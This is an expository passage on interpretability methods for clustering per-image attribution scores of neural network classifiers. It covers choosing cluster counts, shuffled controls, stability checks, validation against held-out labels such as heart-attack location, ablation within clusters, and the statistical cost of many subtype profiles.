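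### Choosing the number of clusters

To choose the number of groups for GAM, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score. For one example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the best number of clusters is the one with the highest average. The formula needs at least two clusters, so by itself it can never indicate that a class is homogeneous.

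Clustering can find structure where none exists. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) clustered the attributions of many models trained on the same data, rather than those of many examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels, leaving nothing real to learn, the procedure still found two clusters on average. A comparable control for a class profile would shuffle each unit's scores separately among the panda images. This preserves each unit's distribution of scores but removes any tendency of units to vary together. If the shuffled scores cluster as well as the real ones, the clusters are not evidence that groups of units work together.

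Simulated data can test whether clustering recovers known subgroups. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), one simulated class contained two distinct subgroups. HDBSCAN, a clustering method that determines the number of clusters itself, recovered both from the attributions of each of the three classifiers tested. So clustering can find real subtypes when they are well separated, though such separation is easier to arrange in a simulation than in photographs.

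### Whether clusters survive a change of data or method

Groupings that arise by chance should change when the data change slightly. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses this idea to find stable clusters. In one example, the method describes the fuel economy prediction for each of 157 cars with eight coefficients. It repeats the fit 100 times with small random changes to the response and clusters the cars each time. Evidence accumulation then counts how often each pair of cars lands in the same cluster and groups the cars that usually do. This produced three stable groups. The number of cylinders was predictive among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement among the most efficient. A study of panda images could do the same by resampling the images.

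Stability rules out chance but not systematic errors in the attribution method. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* compared clusters of models based on LIME with clusters based on SHAP, which scores features with a formula from cooperative game theory. The two clusterings agreed on 72.1 per cent of the models. Clustering the models by their predictions instead found a single group in 97 of 100 repetitions. According to the paper, features with overlapping information could produce different explanations even when the mechanisms are the same. Redundant units could have the same effect if small changes in an image shift the credit from one unit to its near-duplicate.

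Clusters may also follow the style of the photographs. Blurred images formed prototypes for several ImageNet classes, such as milk cans. The network uses blur as evidence for these classes, but a cluster of dark photographs might only reflect weaker activations overall. Normalising each image's scores would remove that difference in overall strength.

A better check compares the clusters with information that was not used to form them. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise heart attacks without distinguishing their location, and then clustered 702 recordings of attacks at the front of the heart and 1,250 at the bottom. Clusters based on attributions matched the location in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for clusters based on the recordings themselves and 61 per cent for those based on hidden activations. Putting every recording in one group would score 64 per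 cent. The researchers used the known locations to choose the best clustering procedure for each representation, so 90 per cent is an upper estimate. They did not cluster the relevance of hidden units, which might have done better than the activations.

The researchers then clustered one type of heart attack with no known subdivision and found a severe group and a milder one. In one network, 69 per cent of the milder group were women, compared with 53 per cent overall. The researchers examined ten of these women's recordings in detail, and all would count as normal variants by modern standards. The clusters reflected a change in diagnostic practice that was missing from the labels.

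### Ablation within a cluster

None of these checks shows that the network depends on different units in different clusters. To test this, a researcher can remove the highest-ranked units of one subtype and measure the output on that subtype and on the others. If G is the unit for fences, removing it should lower the panda logit sharply on the fenced images and hardly at all on the rest. Clustering and ablation should use separate images, because otherwise the grouping will partly fit the noise in the scores used for the ranking.

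The evaluation of PCX included part of such a test. For each image, Dreyer and colleagues set channels to zero in the order given by the nearest prototype and measured the drop in the logit. If subtypes rely on very different channels, using more prototypes should give a better order and a steeper drop. The number of prototypes made no significant difference over the full sequence of removals, but having more did help when they removed only the top 10 per cent of channels. For the 20 ImageNet classes tested, one profile per class ordered most channels about as well as several did, and the extra profiles mainly improved the choice of the first few. This is consistent with the small gap that Leino and colleagues found between the class order and each image's own order. The result doesn't rule out rare subtypes, because they have little effect on an average over images.

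### The cost of many profiles

Rare subtypes are the least visible in a class mean and the hardest to describe. If a reliable average takes 100 images, a subtype that makes up 2 per cent of a class requires about 5,000 images of the class. A sample of 50 images has a 36 per cent chance of not including the subtype.

Dividing classes into subtypes also increases the number of comparisons between classes. One profile for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives about 500,000 pairs, while five profiles per class give about 12.5 million. Testing 4,096 units for every subtype would take about 20 million tests, each with fewer images than a test on the whole class. A unit is also more likely to look shared by chance, because two classes with five subtypes each have 25 pairs of subtypes in which it could match.

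It is therefore reasonable to compare classes using one profile each and look for subtypes only where the comparison matters. Using a single prototype per class, Dreyer and colleagues found clear groups of fish and birds among the first 20 ImageNet classes, and a cosine similarity of 0.80 between two songbirds, the brambling and the robin. To learn which units those two birds share, a researcher could then cluster only their images and report the proportion of each class's images on which each shared unit matters.
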